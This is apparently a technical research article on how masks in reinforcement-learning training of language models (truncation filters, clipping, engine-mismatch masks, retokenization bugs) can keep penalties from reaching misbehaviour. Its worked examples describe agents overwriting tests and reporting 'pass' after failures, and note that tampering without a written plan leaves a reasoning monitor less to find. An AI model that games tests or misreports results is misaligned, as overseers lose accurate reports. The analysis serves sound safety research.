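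The logs of such a run would show a penalty for every unfinished rollout. For example, a group of 16 rollouts, the size that Zeng and colleagues used, might contain seven correct answers that earn 1.2 each (1 for the answer and 0.2 for the format), seven wrong answers that earn 0, and two unfinished rollouts that earn −0.2 each. The mean reward is (7 × 1.2 − 2 × 0.2)/16 = 0.5, compared with 0.525 if the unfinished rollouts had earned 0. The penalty therefore lowers the baseline by 0.025 and raises each finished rollout's advantage by the same amount, before division by the standard deviation. As a result, the update discourages wrong answers slightly less. The unfinished rollouts would have had an advantage of −0.7 before that division, but the mask sets their contribution to zero.

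Zeng and colleagues treat malformed tool calls differently. If the agent writes a call that breaks the required format, the software ends the rollout at once and gives it the same reward of −0.2, but leaves the agent's tokens in the loss. In the example group, the malformed call would get the full −0.7. They introduced this rule because an earlier version reported the error to the agent and let it continue, and after about 40 steps the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, often collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. A truncated rollout that is masked and a rollout ended by a malformed call can therefore have the same reward in the log, but only the second reward directly affects the tokens that earned it.

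Masking void rollouts seems to have been a good choice for task performance. The table compares it with keeping unfinished rollouts in the loss as negative examples, both with Qwen3-8B. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Void rollouts masked | Void rollouts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (average) | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| WebWalkerQA | 0.474 | 0.432 |
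| GAIA, best of four attempts | 0.510 | 0.497 |

Without the mask, all four scores fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to less stable training. Another possible reason is that their agents tended to search too little, and penalising rollouts that ran out of turns would discourage long searches further. The comparison does not show how agents behaved inside the void rollouts.

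### Does masking remove noise or pressure?

kalomaze thinks that developers should never exclude such rollouts: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." On this view a mask doesn't teach the policy to avoid anything, because the policy never gets feedback on what happened in the masked text. A developer who dislikes something in the rollouts should lower its reward and let training act on it.

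The post also argues that filtering creates a mismatch between training and use, because training ignores long responses but users still see them. The mismatch is likely to be worst on hard problems, which need more reasoning. Suppose the software samples 16 responses per prompt, and the length limit cuts off one on an easy prompt but 12 on a hard one. The loss then includes 15 responses to the easy prompt and 4 to the hard one, so the policy practises mostly on prompts it can already answer briefly.

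kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as a warning. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability, particularly when they reused each batch for several updates. They then reported that training rewards kept rising while results on separate tests got worse. They later said that increasing the batch size from 32 prompts to 128 had solved the problem. kalomaze reads their graphs less optimistically. On one dataset, the run with 64 prompts collapsed and the run with 128 had not collapsed yet. On another, the run with 32 collapsed and the run with 64 stayed stable, but the run with 128 seemed to be getting worse again.

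This is weak evidence against the mask. kalomaze admits that there were too many confounding factors to blame the filtering, and testing its effect would require repeating the same run without it. However, the rising rewards and falling test results resemble the early peak and decline that Li and colleagues saw under complete masking, in an experiment that deliberately varied the mask.

The main reply is the one in *DAPO*: a low reward for a sound but unfinished argument is itself misleading. The policy gets pressure, but some of it points the wrong way. How much depends on two numbers, the share of responses that hit the limit and the share of those that would have been right with more room. If 30% are truncated and half of them were on course for a correct answer, 15% of all responses get the wrong label. If 3% are truncated and most are loops, so that only one in ten would have recovered,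 the figure is 0.3%. (These rates are invented, apart from the 30%, which is what Liu, Yang and colleagues saw at 8K.)

Whether an unfinished answer should get a low reward depends on how people will use the model. If the model will run under the same length limit, an unfinished answer is a failure and the low reward is accurate. If an 8K stage only prepares the model for later stages at 32K, the same reward penalises reasoning that the developers will soon want. kalomaze's argument is strongest in the first case and *DAPO*'s in the second. As the previous section argued, neither case is a reason to mask a penalty for misconduct.

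### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. It leaves out Verma's run and Open-R1, since neither included a controlled comparison.

| Study | Limit during training | Truncated at first | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8K | About 40% in the main run | None when tested at 32K |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 8K | About 30% | Clear gain |
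| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8K | Not given | Clear gain |
| Li and colleagues, complete mask | 8K | Not given | Early peak, then decline |
| *DAPO* | 20K | Not given | Gain of 6 points |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 20K | Not given | Little gain |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 32K | Not given | Loss of about 1 to 3 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | Eight turns, or the token limit | 10–15% | Gain of about 1 to 4 points |

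The length limit explains much of this pattern. A short limit cuts off many responses that were going well, so masking them removes many wrong labels. As the limit rises, fewer responses reach it, and a larger share of those that do are stuck in loops. Masking then removes few wrong labels but still weakens the incentive to finish. That would explain why Liu, Yang and colleagues found that masking helped less at each stage and finally hurt.

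The limit can't explain the disagreement at 8K, where He and colleagues found no benefit. Liu, Yang and colleagues used fairly simple questions in their 8K stage, most of which a much larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Many of their truncated responses may have been close to an answer, which would have made a low reward especially misleading. He and colleagues started from a different model and filtered their problems for difficulty. They also give more weight to later results, and in their runs the low rewards at 8K did no visible harm at 32K. Since both teams changed several things at once, this explanation is a guess.

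*DAPO*'s gain at 20K is also hard to explain. One difference is that *DAPO* made 16 updates on each batch of responses, so later updates used text generated by an earlier version of the policy. Open-R1's developers also found filtering most important when they reused data. Perhaps large negative advantages on very long responses do more damage when data is reused, and the mask helps by removing them. But Liu, Yang and colleagues made only one update per batch and still benefited from filtering at 8K, so reusing data can't be the only reason to filter.

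The results also depend on how long training runs. When Li and colleagues used complete masking, performance peaked early at a level that would have counted as a success, but by the end of training it had fallen enough to count as a failure.

The truncation rates in these studies may be more informative about misconduct than the accuracy scores, because they show how much text a mask can exempt from penalties. If 40% of responses stop at 8,000 tokens and the rest average 4,000 (an assumed figure), truncated responses contain 57% of all tokens. A filter that masks them would prevent any penalty from acting directly on more than half of the policy's output. If the software also masked before computing the baseline, as in the version where He and colleagues saw truncation rise, the exempt share would grow during training while accuracy among the finished responses kept improving.

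## Which masks added for training stability drop penalised tokens?

Training software often drops the gradient of a token whose probability has changed too much since the policy sampled it, because such tokens can make training unstable. Several of these masks can cancel a penalty. This does little harm when an update has already made the penalised behaviour rarer, because the penalty resumes with the next batch of rollouts. It is riskier when the apparent change is only a numerical error, because the software may keep dropping the tokens responsible while the model misbehaves as often as before.

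### Why the sampling policy differs from the updated one

One reason the policy being trained differs from the one that wrote the text is that developers use each batch for several updates. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026) explain in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* that large models need big batches of rollouts to keep the hardware busy, and that the software then usually splits each batch into smaller ones and updates the policy on each. After the first update, the remaining text in the batch comes from an earlier version of the policy.

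Asynchronous sampling, in which rollouts continue after a weight update, has the same effect. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, it cuts the time per training step by more than half, to about 1,500 seconds.

Probabilities can also differ when the weights are identical. An *inference engine* generates the text quickly, a *training engine* computes the gradients, and the two round their arithmetic differently. The effect is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two engines on a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model and found that they used the same experts in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. Zhao, Liu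 and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between the engines is wider late in long responses and grows during training.

Yu and colleagues separate two ratios:

- The *update ratio* is the usual probability ratio, with the training engine computing both probabilities.
- The *engine ratio* is the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's, both with the weights that sampled the token.

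If the software instead divides by the probability that the inference engine recorded, the probability ratio is the product of the two and is no longer exactly 1 for fresh rollouts.

### How clipping switches off a penalty

For each token, PPO and GRPO maximise

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the probability ratio, A the advantage and ε the bound. The clip function moves ρ to the nearest value in the range. When A is negative, the larger ratio gives the smaller product, so the expression equals A · max(ρ, 1 − ε). Above 1 − ε, its gradient is A · ρ · ∇log π. Below 1 − ε, the expression is constant and the gradient is zero. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from the Gap*, write the same rule as a switch that is on for a negative advantage only while ρ is at least 1 − ε.

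Suppose the policy sampled the first token of the command that overwrites the tests with probability 0.30, and an update on the same batch has since lowered that probability to 0.22. The ratio is 0.22/0.30 = 0.733. With a bound of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8. The ratio is below it, so the penalty on this token no longer contributes to the gradient.

The pause lasts only until the next batch. If the policy samples the token again at 0.22, the ratio starts at 1 and the penalty can push the probability down to 0.176 before clipping stops it. If each batch stopped exactly at the cutoff, sixteen batches would lower the token's probability from 0.30 to below 0.01. A whole command can become rare much faster, because the limit applies to each token separately. If all twenty tokens in a command become 20% less likely, the command's probability falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its previous value.

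Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. Yu and colleagues set its lower clipping range to 0.0003, so a penalised response drops out of the loss once its tokens have become, on average, 0.03% less likely.

### Dual clipping and tokens that became more likely

Ordinary clipping puts no upper limit on a penalised token's ratio. If other updates on the same batch make the token four times as likely, the ratio multiplies its gradient by four. *Dual clipping* prevents such large updates by capping the loss. In the code in *ASPO Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization*, a technical write-up, the cap for a token with a negative advantage A is −A · c, where c is a constant. Once the ratio passes c, the loss stops changing and the token's gradient is zero.

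The table shows the factor that multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability, before averaging. The policy sampled the token with probability 0.30, the token's advantage is −1.732, ε is 0.2 and c is 3.

| Current probability | Ratio | Ordinary clipping | Dual clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.90 | −1.56 | −1.56 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | −3.46 | −3.46 |
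| 0.95 | 3.17 | −5.48 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy now produces the penalised token almost every time, yet the penalty has no direct effect on it. This should be rare, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so with c = 3 it can only happen to tokens sampled with a probability below 1/3. It should also be brief, because the next batch would sample the token at 0.95, so the ratio would be 1 and the full penalty would apply.

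The mask in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) always keeps a token if the update would move its probability back towards its value under the sampling policy, so a penalised token that has become more likely stays in the loss.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's mask for negative responses

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes a mask that drops whole responses. It sets every token of a response y to 0 if the advantage is negative and

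(1/|y|) · Σₜ log( π_old(yₜ) / π_θ(yₜ) ) > δ

|y| is the length of the response, π_old is the probability recorded by the inference engine, π_θ is the current probability, and δ is a threshold. The average estimates the per-token KL divergence between the two policies, including the effects of both weight updates and disagreement between the inference and training engines. A response exceeds the threshold when the geometric mean of its token ratios π_θ/π_old falls below e^(−δ), which is 0.905 for δ = 0.1.

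Responses with a positive advantage stay in the loss however far they have drifted. DeepSeek reasons that a model gains most from learning from its own mistakes, whereas bad responses far from its current policy can mislead or destabilise training. Glazyrina and colleagues suggest this is because many of the competing tokens that gain probability from a penalty are irrelevant. DeepSeek found that the mask stabilised some training that would otherwise have been unstable. Its description of the mask doesn't include a value for δ or the share of responses removed.

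The average is a problem for a penalty because it depends mostly on tokens outside the penalised span. An example is a 1,000-token response that contains the twenty-token command, with δ = 0.1.

- If each token of the command has become ten times less likely and the rest has not changed, the average is 20 × 2.303/1,000 = 0.046. The response stays in the loss.
- If the command is as likely as before and the other 980 tokens have each become 10% less likely, the average is 980 × 0.105/1,000 = 0.103. The response drops out.

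So the mask can keep a response even when the policy has almost stopped producing the misconduct in it, and can drop one whose misconduct is as likely as before. The second case could happen when training changes the wording of the policy's reasoning more than its decision to cheat.

Positive and negative log-ratios can also cancel out in the average, so *CARM* (2026) averages their absolute values. At the same threshold, this measure flags every response that the signed average flags, and usually more, which could exempt more penalised text from the policy gradient.

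DeepSeek also reduces the numerical gap directly by making the training engine use the same experts that the inference engine chose, which leaves less for the mask to remove.

### Masks for disagreement between the engines

IcePop, a method from Zhao and colleagues, masks individual tokens whose engine ratio falls outside a fixed range. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, uses a range of 0.5 to 5. A masked token contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever its advantage, while every other token's gradient is multiplied by its engine ratio. On Ring-1T, ordinary GRPO became unstable as the gap between the engines grew, and IcePop largely prevented this.

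INTELLECT-3's training used *masked importance sampling*, which drops tokens whose ratio is too high. It also dropped a whole rollout if any token's ratio fell below 0.00001. Long rollouts are more likely to contain such a token. At an invented rate of one in a million tokens, the rule would remove 0.1% of rollouts with 1,000 tokens but 6% of those with 65,536, the training's maximum context length.

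Yu and colleagues measured how much several corrections affect. They trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on grade-school mathematics and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Correction | What it does | Share affected | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 30.99 |
| TIS | Caps the engine ratio at 2 | 0.76% of tokens | 31.40 |
| KPop | Masks tokens by KL divergence | 1.33% of tokens | 33.50 |
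| IcePop | Masks tokens outside 0.5 to 5 | 3.64% of tokens | 34.18 |
| CIS, their own method | Caps high ratios, more tightly for confident tokens | 3.81% of tokens | 34.78 |
| Seq-MIS | Masks whole responses | 94.56% of responses | 31.15 |

Seq-MIS removes so much because it multiplies the engine ratios of all tokens and keeps a response only if the product is between 0.5 and 2. A response of 300 tokens with an average ratio of 0.997 fails, since 0.997³⁰⁰ is 0.41. DeepSeek's measure divides by the length, so small differences do not add up. If a developer used Seq-MIS in a run like this and it masked penalised responses at the same rate, about 19 in 20 would have no direct effect.

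IcePop's 3.64% looks harmless by comparison, but it matters which tokens these are. Yu and colleagues derive the formula

engine ratio = p + (1 − p) · eᵈ

where p is the training engine's probability and d is the disagreement between the engines in log-odds. With d = −1, the ratio is 0.43 for a token with p = 0.1, which IcePop masks, and 0.94 for a token with p = 0.9, which it keeps. The ratio is always greater than p, so the lower bound of 0.5 can only remove tokens to which the training engine gives a probability below 0.5.

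Misconduct may well begin with such a token. Suppose the inference engine gave the first token of the command a probability of 0.30 and the training engine gives it 0.12. The ratio is 0.4, so IcePop masks it. The other nineteen tokens are easy to predict once the command has begun, so suppose each has a probability of 0.99 in both engines. Coverage is then 95%. But the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.88 for the first token and 0.01 for each of the others. The mask therefore removes 0.88 out of 1.07, or 82% of the push that an uncorrected update would apply, including all of the push on the token that began the misconduct.

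A mask that acts on a large share of tokens can likewise be harmless. In Yu and colleagues' first version of KPop, the software reported acting on 22% of tokens because of a rounding fault. Most of these tokens had a probability of exactly 1 in both engines, so they would have contributed nothing to the policy gradient anyway.

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed KPop because they found that IcePop masks too many improbable tokens. They also saw IcePop mask fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the engines widened, so a falling masked share does not prove that the engines agree. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the masked share instead rose from below 1%.

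It is unclear whether training needs the lower bound. On a trained model, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with an engine ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance, yet IcePop mostly masks tokens with a ratio below 0.5. CIS keeps those tokens in the loss with their small weights, so the first token of the command would keep 40% of its penalty. CIS also had the highest average accuracy on all three models tested. But when Guo and colleagues used a range of 0.4 to 5, which keeps slightly more of the low-ratio tokens, the gap between the engines grew dramatically. Neither team trained with a penalty for misconduct.

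### TorchRL's drift mask

PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*, part of the reinforcement-learning library TorchRL, includes an optional mask for tokens that have drifted. It removes a token from the loss if

½ · (log ρ)² > threshold

With a threshold of 0.04, the mask keeps tokens with ratios between about 0.75 and 1.33. It drops the token whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.22, as clipping does. Because the mask ignores the sign of the advantage, it also drops a penalised token whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.42, which ordinary clipping would have kept.

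The code compares the current probabilities with those stored at sampling, so the drift that the mask measures starts again near zero with each new batch. The documentation describes this as drift from a "reference" distribution, which could also mean a fixed copy of the model from before training. If the code used a fixed copy, the mask could protect a behaviour indefinitely. A token whose probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.30 during training would exceed the threshold in every batch, and no penalty could act on it directly until something else made it rare again.

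### Has the behaviour really become rarer?

The same low ratio can have two very different causes. In both columns below, the current probability is 40% of the recorded one.

| Probability of the command's first token | An update made it rarer | The engines disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, at sampling | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Training engine, same weights | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Training engine, now | 0.12 | 0.12 |
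| Inference engine, next batch | About 0.12 | About 0.30 |

If the software clips against the inference engine's record, the penalty stops in both cases. In the first case, the penalty has already had most of its effect for this batch. In the second, it has had no effect, so the next batch will contain the command just as often. Users also get their answers from an inference engine, so they would see the behaviour with probability 0.30. IcePop masks the token only in the second case, because its ratio leaves out updates made after sampling.

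A behaviour could survive this way only if the engines disagreed in the same direction nearly every time, which seems unlikely as a general pattern. Yu and colleagues found a median disagreement of about zero at every level of confidence, and the context varies from rollout to rollout. Even if the mask dropped the first token in 36% of penalised responses, ten times IcePop's average share, the other 64% would still discourage it. Ratios are biased somewhat low, because the inference engine samples a token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. No known experiment has checked whether the engines disagree persistently about a particular penalised command.

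Masks on whole responses are a greater concern, especially one-sided masks. Seq-MIS removes rewarded and penalised responses alike, so it slows all training. DeepSeek's mask removes only responses with a negative advantage. If half of the penalised responses exceeded its threshold, the direct pressure against the misconduct would fall by about half. Responses that contained the misconduct but still scored above average would keep their full positive advantage.

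## How do masks come to cover the wrong tokens by mistake?

Unlike stability masks, which drop tokens by design, some masks cover penalised tokens because of a bug. This usually happens when the software converts the sampled tokens to text and later rebuilds the tokens or the mask from that text. The rebuilt tokens can differ from the sampled ones, so a penalty may miss part of the misconduct and apply to a neighbouring tool output instead. Indexing errors and missing template markers have similar effects. These bugs can affect a few rollouts or all of them, and they usually don't show up in the loss curve.

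### From messages to tokens and back

Agent software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. A *chat template* joins the messages into one string and marks where each turn begins and ends. A *tokeniser* then cuts the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own numeric ID.

Most tokenisers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary, so the same string can be made from different tokens. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an article on the training framework Miles, gives the example of "Hello", which can be one token or the pair "Hel" and "lo". The tokeniser always splits a given string the same way, but a policy samples one token at a time and can produce either version. If the policy samples the pair, decoding gives "Hello", and encoding that word again gives the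 single token.

The software has to decode the model's tokens into text to find any tool calls. Hugging Face describes the loop that most people write first, which adds the decoded text to the message list, encodes the whole list again for the next turn, and encodes it once more at the end for training. By then the software has no record of which tokens the model wrote, so it has to rebuild the mask by searching for the turn markers.

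### How one merged token shifts a mask

Suppose an agent runs some tests, sees that three failed, and writes "pass" in its report. A monitor penalises that last command. The software recorded a mask during sampling, but it encodes the text again before training, and the encoder merges "test" and "s" into one token. (The example leaves out turn markers.)

| Position | Sampled token | Recorded mask | Token after re-encoding |
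|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 1 | run |
| 2 | test | 1 | tests |
| 3 | s | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | failed |
| 5 | failed | 0 | echo |
| 6 | echo | 1 | pass |
| 7 | pass | 1 | > |
| 8 | > | 1 | report |
| 9 | report | 1 | – |

From position 3 on, each token is one place earlier than its mask value. The word "echo", which begins the penalised command, now has a mask of 0, so coverage falls from 100% to 75%. The tool's "3" has a mask of 1, so the penalty makes the model less likely to predict the true number of failures.

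Each further merge shifts the rest of the rollout by another token. After twenty merges, a twenty-token command that follows a tool output of at least twenty tokens would receive no penalty.

Until March 2026, the tool-output mask in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, could become longer than the response, leaving positions with a mask value but no token. *Fix re-tokenization bug in tool-calling loop by concatenating token IDs* (qgallouedec, 2026) removed the cause. TRL now keeps the sampled IDs unchanged, encodes only the new tool result, and joins the two.

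A length mismatch can reveal the error by crashing the program, but some changes in tokenization leave the length the same. *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), an article by the team behind Microsoft Research's training framework Agent Lightning, gives the example of "HAVING", which a policy might sample as "H" and "AVING" and the encoder might split into "HAV" and "ING". The mask still covers the right word, but a penalty now lowers the probability of "HAV" and does not directly lower that of "H", the token the policy sampled.

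### Three causes in long agent runs

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters on runs of up to 300 or more tool calls. They list three ways in which agent software breaks the match between sampled and trained tokens:

- The policy samples an unusual split, which encoding replaces with the standard one.
- The template deletes any reasoning that comes before the last user message.
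- The software parses a tool call into structured data and writes it out again with different spacing.

Deleting old reasoning makes sense in a chat, where a user message usually starts a new question. But some agent software sends every terminal output as a user message, so each new output causes the reasoning before it to be deleted. If the policy planned its misconduct in that reasoning, the plan is no longer in the training text, so it cannot get a gradient.

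Some rewrites of a tool call, such as turning `{"cmd":"ls"}` into `{"cmd": "ls"}`, change its tokens but not its meaning. However, the Agent Lightning team notes that some parsers also repair broken JSON in the call, so training never acts on the model's real errors. If a developer penalises malformed calls and the training text contains the repaired version, the update discourages the correct form.

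### The token-in, token-out rule

Hugging Face's remedy is never to re-encode text that was decoded from tokens. The software keeps the sampled tokens in a growing list and uses the decoded text only to find tool calls. The source of each piece is known when the software adds it to the list, so the software can write the mask at the same time. Developers call this *token-in, token-out*.

Only the tool's reply still needs the template, which wraps it in turn markers. The software renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool message and appends the difference to the list. This works only if adding the message leaves everything before it unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 met this condition.

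Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block only in the last assistant turn. When a tool message follows, that turn is no longer last, so the block disappears. If the block is four tokens long, the subtraction cuts the first four tokens off the wrapped reply. The fix changes one line of the template so that the block always appears.

The test covers only tool messages, so a template that passes can still delete reasoning when a user message arrives. This matters for agents that receive terminal output as user messages.

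Yang and colleagues follow the same rule and set the mask to 1 only on tokens that the policy sampled. They audited 1,402 samples and found that every token in the loss matched the sampled one. The audit counted only tokens in the loss, so it would have missed a sampled token with a mask of 0. The average gap between the two engines' log-probabilities was 0.013 with these measures and 0.021 without them, but this comparison also included replaying the sampler's choice of experts.

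Some software handles a mismatch by leaving text out. Fireworks AI documents a mode that renders the full history again, tries to align the latest action with the recorded tokens, and splits the run if it can't. More drift means more splits or masked spans. This is safe for the remaining tokens, but malformed tool calls are probably the hardest to align, so a penalty on them could lose many of its examples.

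Joining the turns can also go wrong when the sampled tokens are intact. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* warns that if the software picks the wrong joining routine for a model, the model trains on turn boundaries that its template never produces, such as one missing its newline. This mistake raises no error at runtime. Miles sometimes masks a boundary token on purpose. GLM-4.7 ends its turn with a marker for the role it predicts will come next. If a different role follows, Miles replaces the marker and sets its mask to 0, so the model's choice of marker gets no gradient.

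### How much does a different split change the update?

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. They computed one update on eight rollouts with their original tokens and another after splitting some tokens in two, keeping the rewards and advantages the same. They also computed an update on a different batch from the same task. Their ratio R is 1 if splitting tokens moves the update as far as replacing the batch does.

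| Tokens split (Qwen2.5-0.5B, three-digit addition) | R |
|---|---|
| One per rollout, as late as possible | 0.433 |
| One per rollout, at random | 0.556 |
| One per rollout, as early as possible | 0.715 |
| About a third of all tokens | 0.945 |

Editing one token per rollout, or about one in 25, moved the update roughly half as far as new data would. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over training, but Dong and Qin measured this only among batches at the same checkpoint.

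Such edits are much rarer in practice. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded 2,048 rollouts from each of four models in three settings. Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school mathematics was the worst case, with 5.2% of rollouts changed. No other model and setting exceeded 0.39%. At most 0.08% of tokens changed. At that rate, a twenty-token command has about a 1.6% chance of containing a changed token, so a different split alone would barely weaken a penalty. With a recorded mask, the share of changed rollouts matters more than the share of changed tokens, because one merge near the start can misalign everything after it.

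Dong and Qin also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed rollouts. In each pair, one model trained on the sampled tokens and the other on the same rollouts with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, and its average lead over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Their preregistered analysis excluded two pairs and gave a lead of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6), but they warn that the exclusion rule favours the sampled tokens. Any effect at realistic rates is probably smaller, since they split over a hundred times as many tokens as were changed in the audit.

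These rates leave out changes to the text itself. In a few constructed cases, re-rendering a conversation preserved the text in 2 of 6, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of 9. Agents make tool calls constantly, which may explain why training collapsed before step 50 when He and Xie ran it without token-in, token-out on a Qwen3-8B mathematics agent that used a Python tool. The agent's reward had at first risen about as fast as it did with token-in, token-out.

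### Indexing errors

A sequence of N tokens gives only N − 1 predictions, because the model's output at each position predicts the token after it. The software must shift the mask by one position to line it up with the log-probabilities. If it doesn't, each token gets the mask value of the token before it, so the first token of every policy turn gets 0 and the first token of every tool output gets 1.

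If a penalised command opens a turn, the error exempts the command's first token, as IcePop did in the earlier example. If that token has a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nineteen has a probability of 0.99, coverage is again 95%, but the error removes 79% of the push. This happens in every rollout, so collecting more data doesn't help. If the turn opens with reasoning instead, the error removes only the first token of the reasoning and does little harm. Yang and colleagues guard against such errors by applying the same offsets to the tokens, masks, probabilities and expert records.

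The sample code in verl's manual shows how easily a mask can end up the wrong length. After each message, the code adds the new tokens to a list, then extends the mask by the length of the whole list. If the list carries over between messages, two messages of ten tokens each produce 20 tokens but 30 mask values. The code is only an illustration, so the software may not have this error.

In Unsloth, another open-source library, the loss function changed the length of the mask but did not return the new version, so a later calculation used the old one. The program stopped with an error about lengths of 828 and 824. *Completion mask fix* (pluesclues, 2026) makes the function return the new mask.

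Verma describes a less obvious fault in TRL, which he calls silent corruption. When the software computes one probability ratio for a whole response, it has one loss value per response but a mask value for every token. Under some settings it multiplies the loss by each mask value and adds up the products, so each response counts once for every unmasked token. This does limited damage to a penalty. The sign stays the same, and on fresh rollouts the result equals DAPO's per-token averaging, so long responses just count more than the developer intended.

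### Empty and full masks

The clearest case of an empty mask comes from supervised training, where a model learns to imitate recorded examples. TRL has an option that restricts the loss to the assistant's text, which it finds by looking for markers in the chat template. Verma reports that Qwen3.5's template has no such markers, and that its developers rejected proposals to add them because they think the training software should handle masking. Some versions of TRL stop with an error when the markers are missing. In other versions, the mask is 0 everywhere and the model learns nothing from the examples. Verma fixes this by adding the markers to the template.

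The opposite mistake is to train on everything, including system prompts, web pages and tool results. Verma warns that this teaches an agent to make up a tool's output instead of calling the tool. If reinforcement learning follows, it has to use a penalty to remove a habit that the masking error helped to create.

The forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* lists further risks. Truncation can remove the assistant's text and leave nothing to train on. In models that read images, the software may expand an image placeholder into many tokens without adjusting the mask. If one placeholder becomes 256 tokens, the mask is off by 255 positions for every later token, a much larger shift than a few merged tokens would cause.

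### Why the loss curve looks normal

With per-response averaging, GRPO's loss on fresh rollouts is zero almost regardless of the mask. Every probability ratio is 1, so if nᵢ is the number of unmasked tokens in response i, then

L = −(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σₜ mᵢₜ · Aᵢ = −(1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

As long as a mask keeps at least one token per response, the value of the loss doesn't depend on which tokens it covers, though the gradient does. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a commenter explains that only the KL term contributes to the logged loss, and that the user's gradient norm was a healthy 0.06 to 0.12.

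| Fault | Loss curve | Why it may look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded tokens | Near zero, with occasional spikes | Most rollouts come back unchanged |
| Mask shifted by one or more places | Near zero | Each response still contributes its own advantage |
| Wrong turn boundaries | Near zero | Only a few tokens per turn are wrong |
| Mask of the wrong length | Often none, because the program crashes | If the lengths happen to match, training continues |
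| One loss value multiplied by a whole mask | Rises and falls with response lengths | Ordinary per-token averaging gives the same value |
| Empty mask in GRPO | Exactly zero | Zero is also the normal value |
| Empty mask in supervised training | Zero or undefined | A KL or other extra term can still produce a curve |
| Full mask in supervised training | Falls smoothly | Much of the tool output is easy to predict |

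A completely empty mask would show up in the gradient norm, because the policy gradient would be zero. A shifted mask is much less likely to show up there, because it covers about as many tokens as the correct mask.

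## Can a penalty weaken a behaviour whose tokens are masked?

Yes, because a mask removes only a token's direct contribution to the policy gradient. The update can still discourage earlier, unmasked tokens that lead up to the behaviour, make other responses to the prompt more likely, or change weights that the model uses in both masked and unmasked contexts. These effects can be weak, and some can even strengthen the behaviour. How far a developer can rely on them depends mostly on how differently the model acts in masked and unmasked contexts.

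### Discouraging the steps that lead up to it

Suppose that in 20% of its rollouts an agent writes down a plan to change the tests, and that it overwrites them in 90% of those rollouts and 5% of the rest. The overall rate of overwriting is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. The command that overwrites the tests is masked but the plan is not, so penalties can still make the plan rarer. If they make it ten times rarer, the overall rate falls to 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%.

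The penalty has prevented most of the tampering without acting on the command. However, almost three quarters of the remaining tampering happens without a written plan, where a monitor that reads the reasoning has less to find. The policy would also still overwrite the tests 90% of the time if a plan came from somewhere else, such as a prefilled opening. (A penalty reaches the tool call behind a masked tool output in the same way.)

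A limited number of tokens can steer a whole response. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), inserting tokens from a model trained by reinforcement learning into a base model's solutions gradually raised accuracy on competition mathematics to the trained model's level. Inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy.

The later tokens may hardly change, though. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses models that learn to refuse harmful requests. Training mostly changes the first few tokens, and the rest of the refusal follows because the model continues what it has started. The gradients are small at late positions, so one update barely changes what the model would write there after a different opening.

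Truncation masks and the freeze rule for rewritten histories leave no earlier tokens in the loss to discourage.

### Moving probability to the other responses

In the earlier group of four, the three honest responses each have an advantage of +0.577, and the masked response, which overwrites the tests, has −1.732. Suppose the responses differ at a single token, where the policy opens either the source file or the test file, and it opens the test file with probability 0.25.

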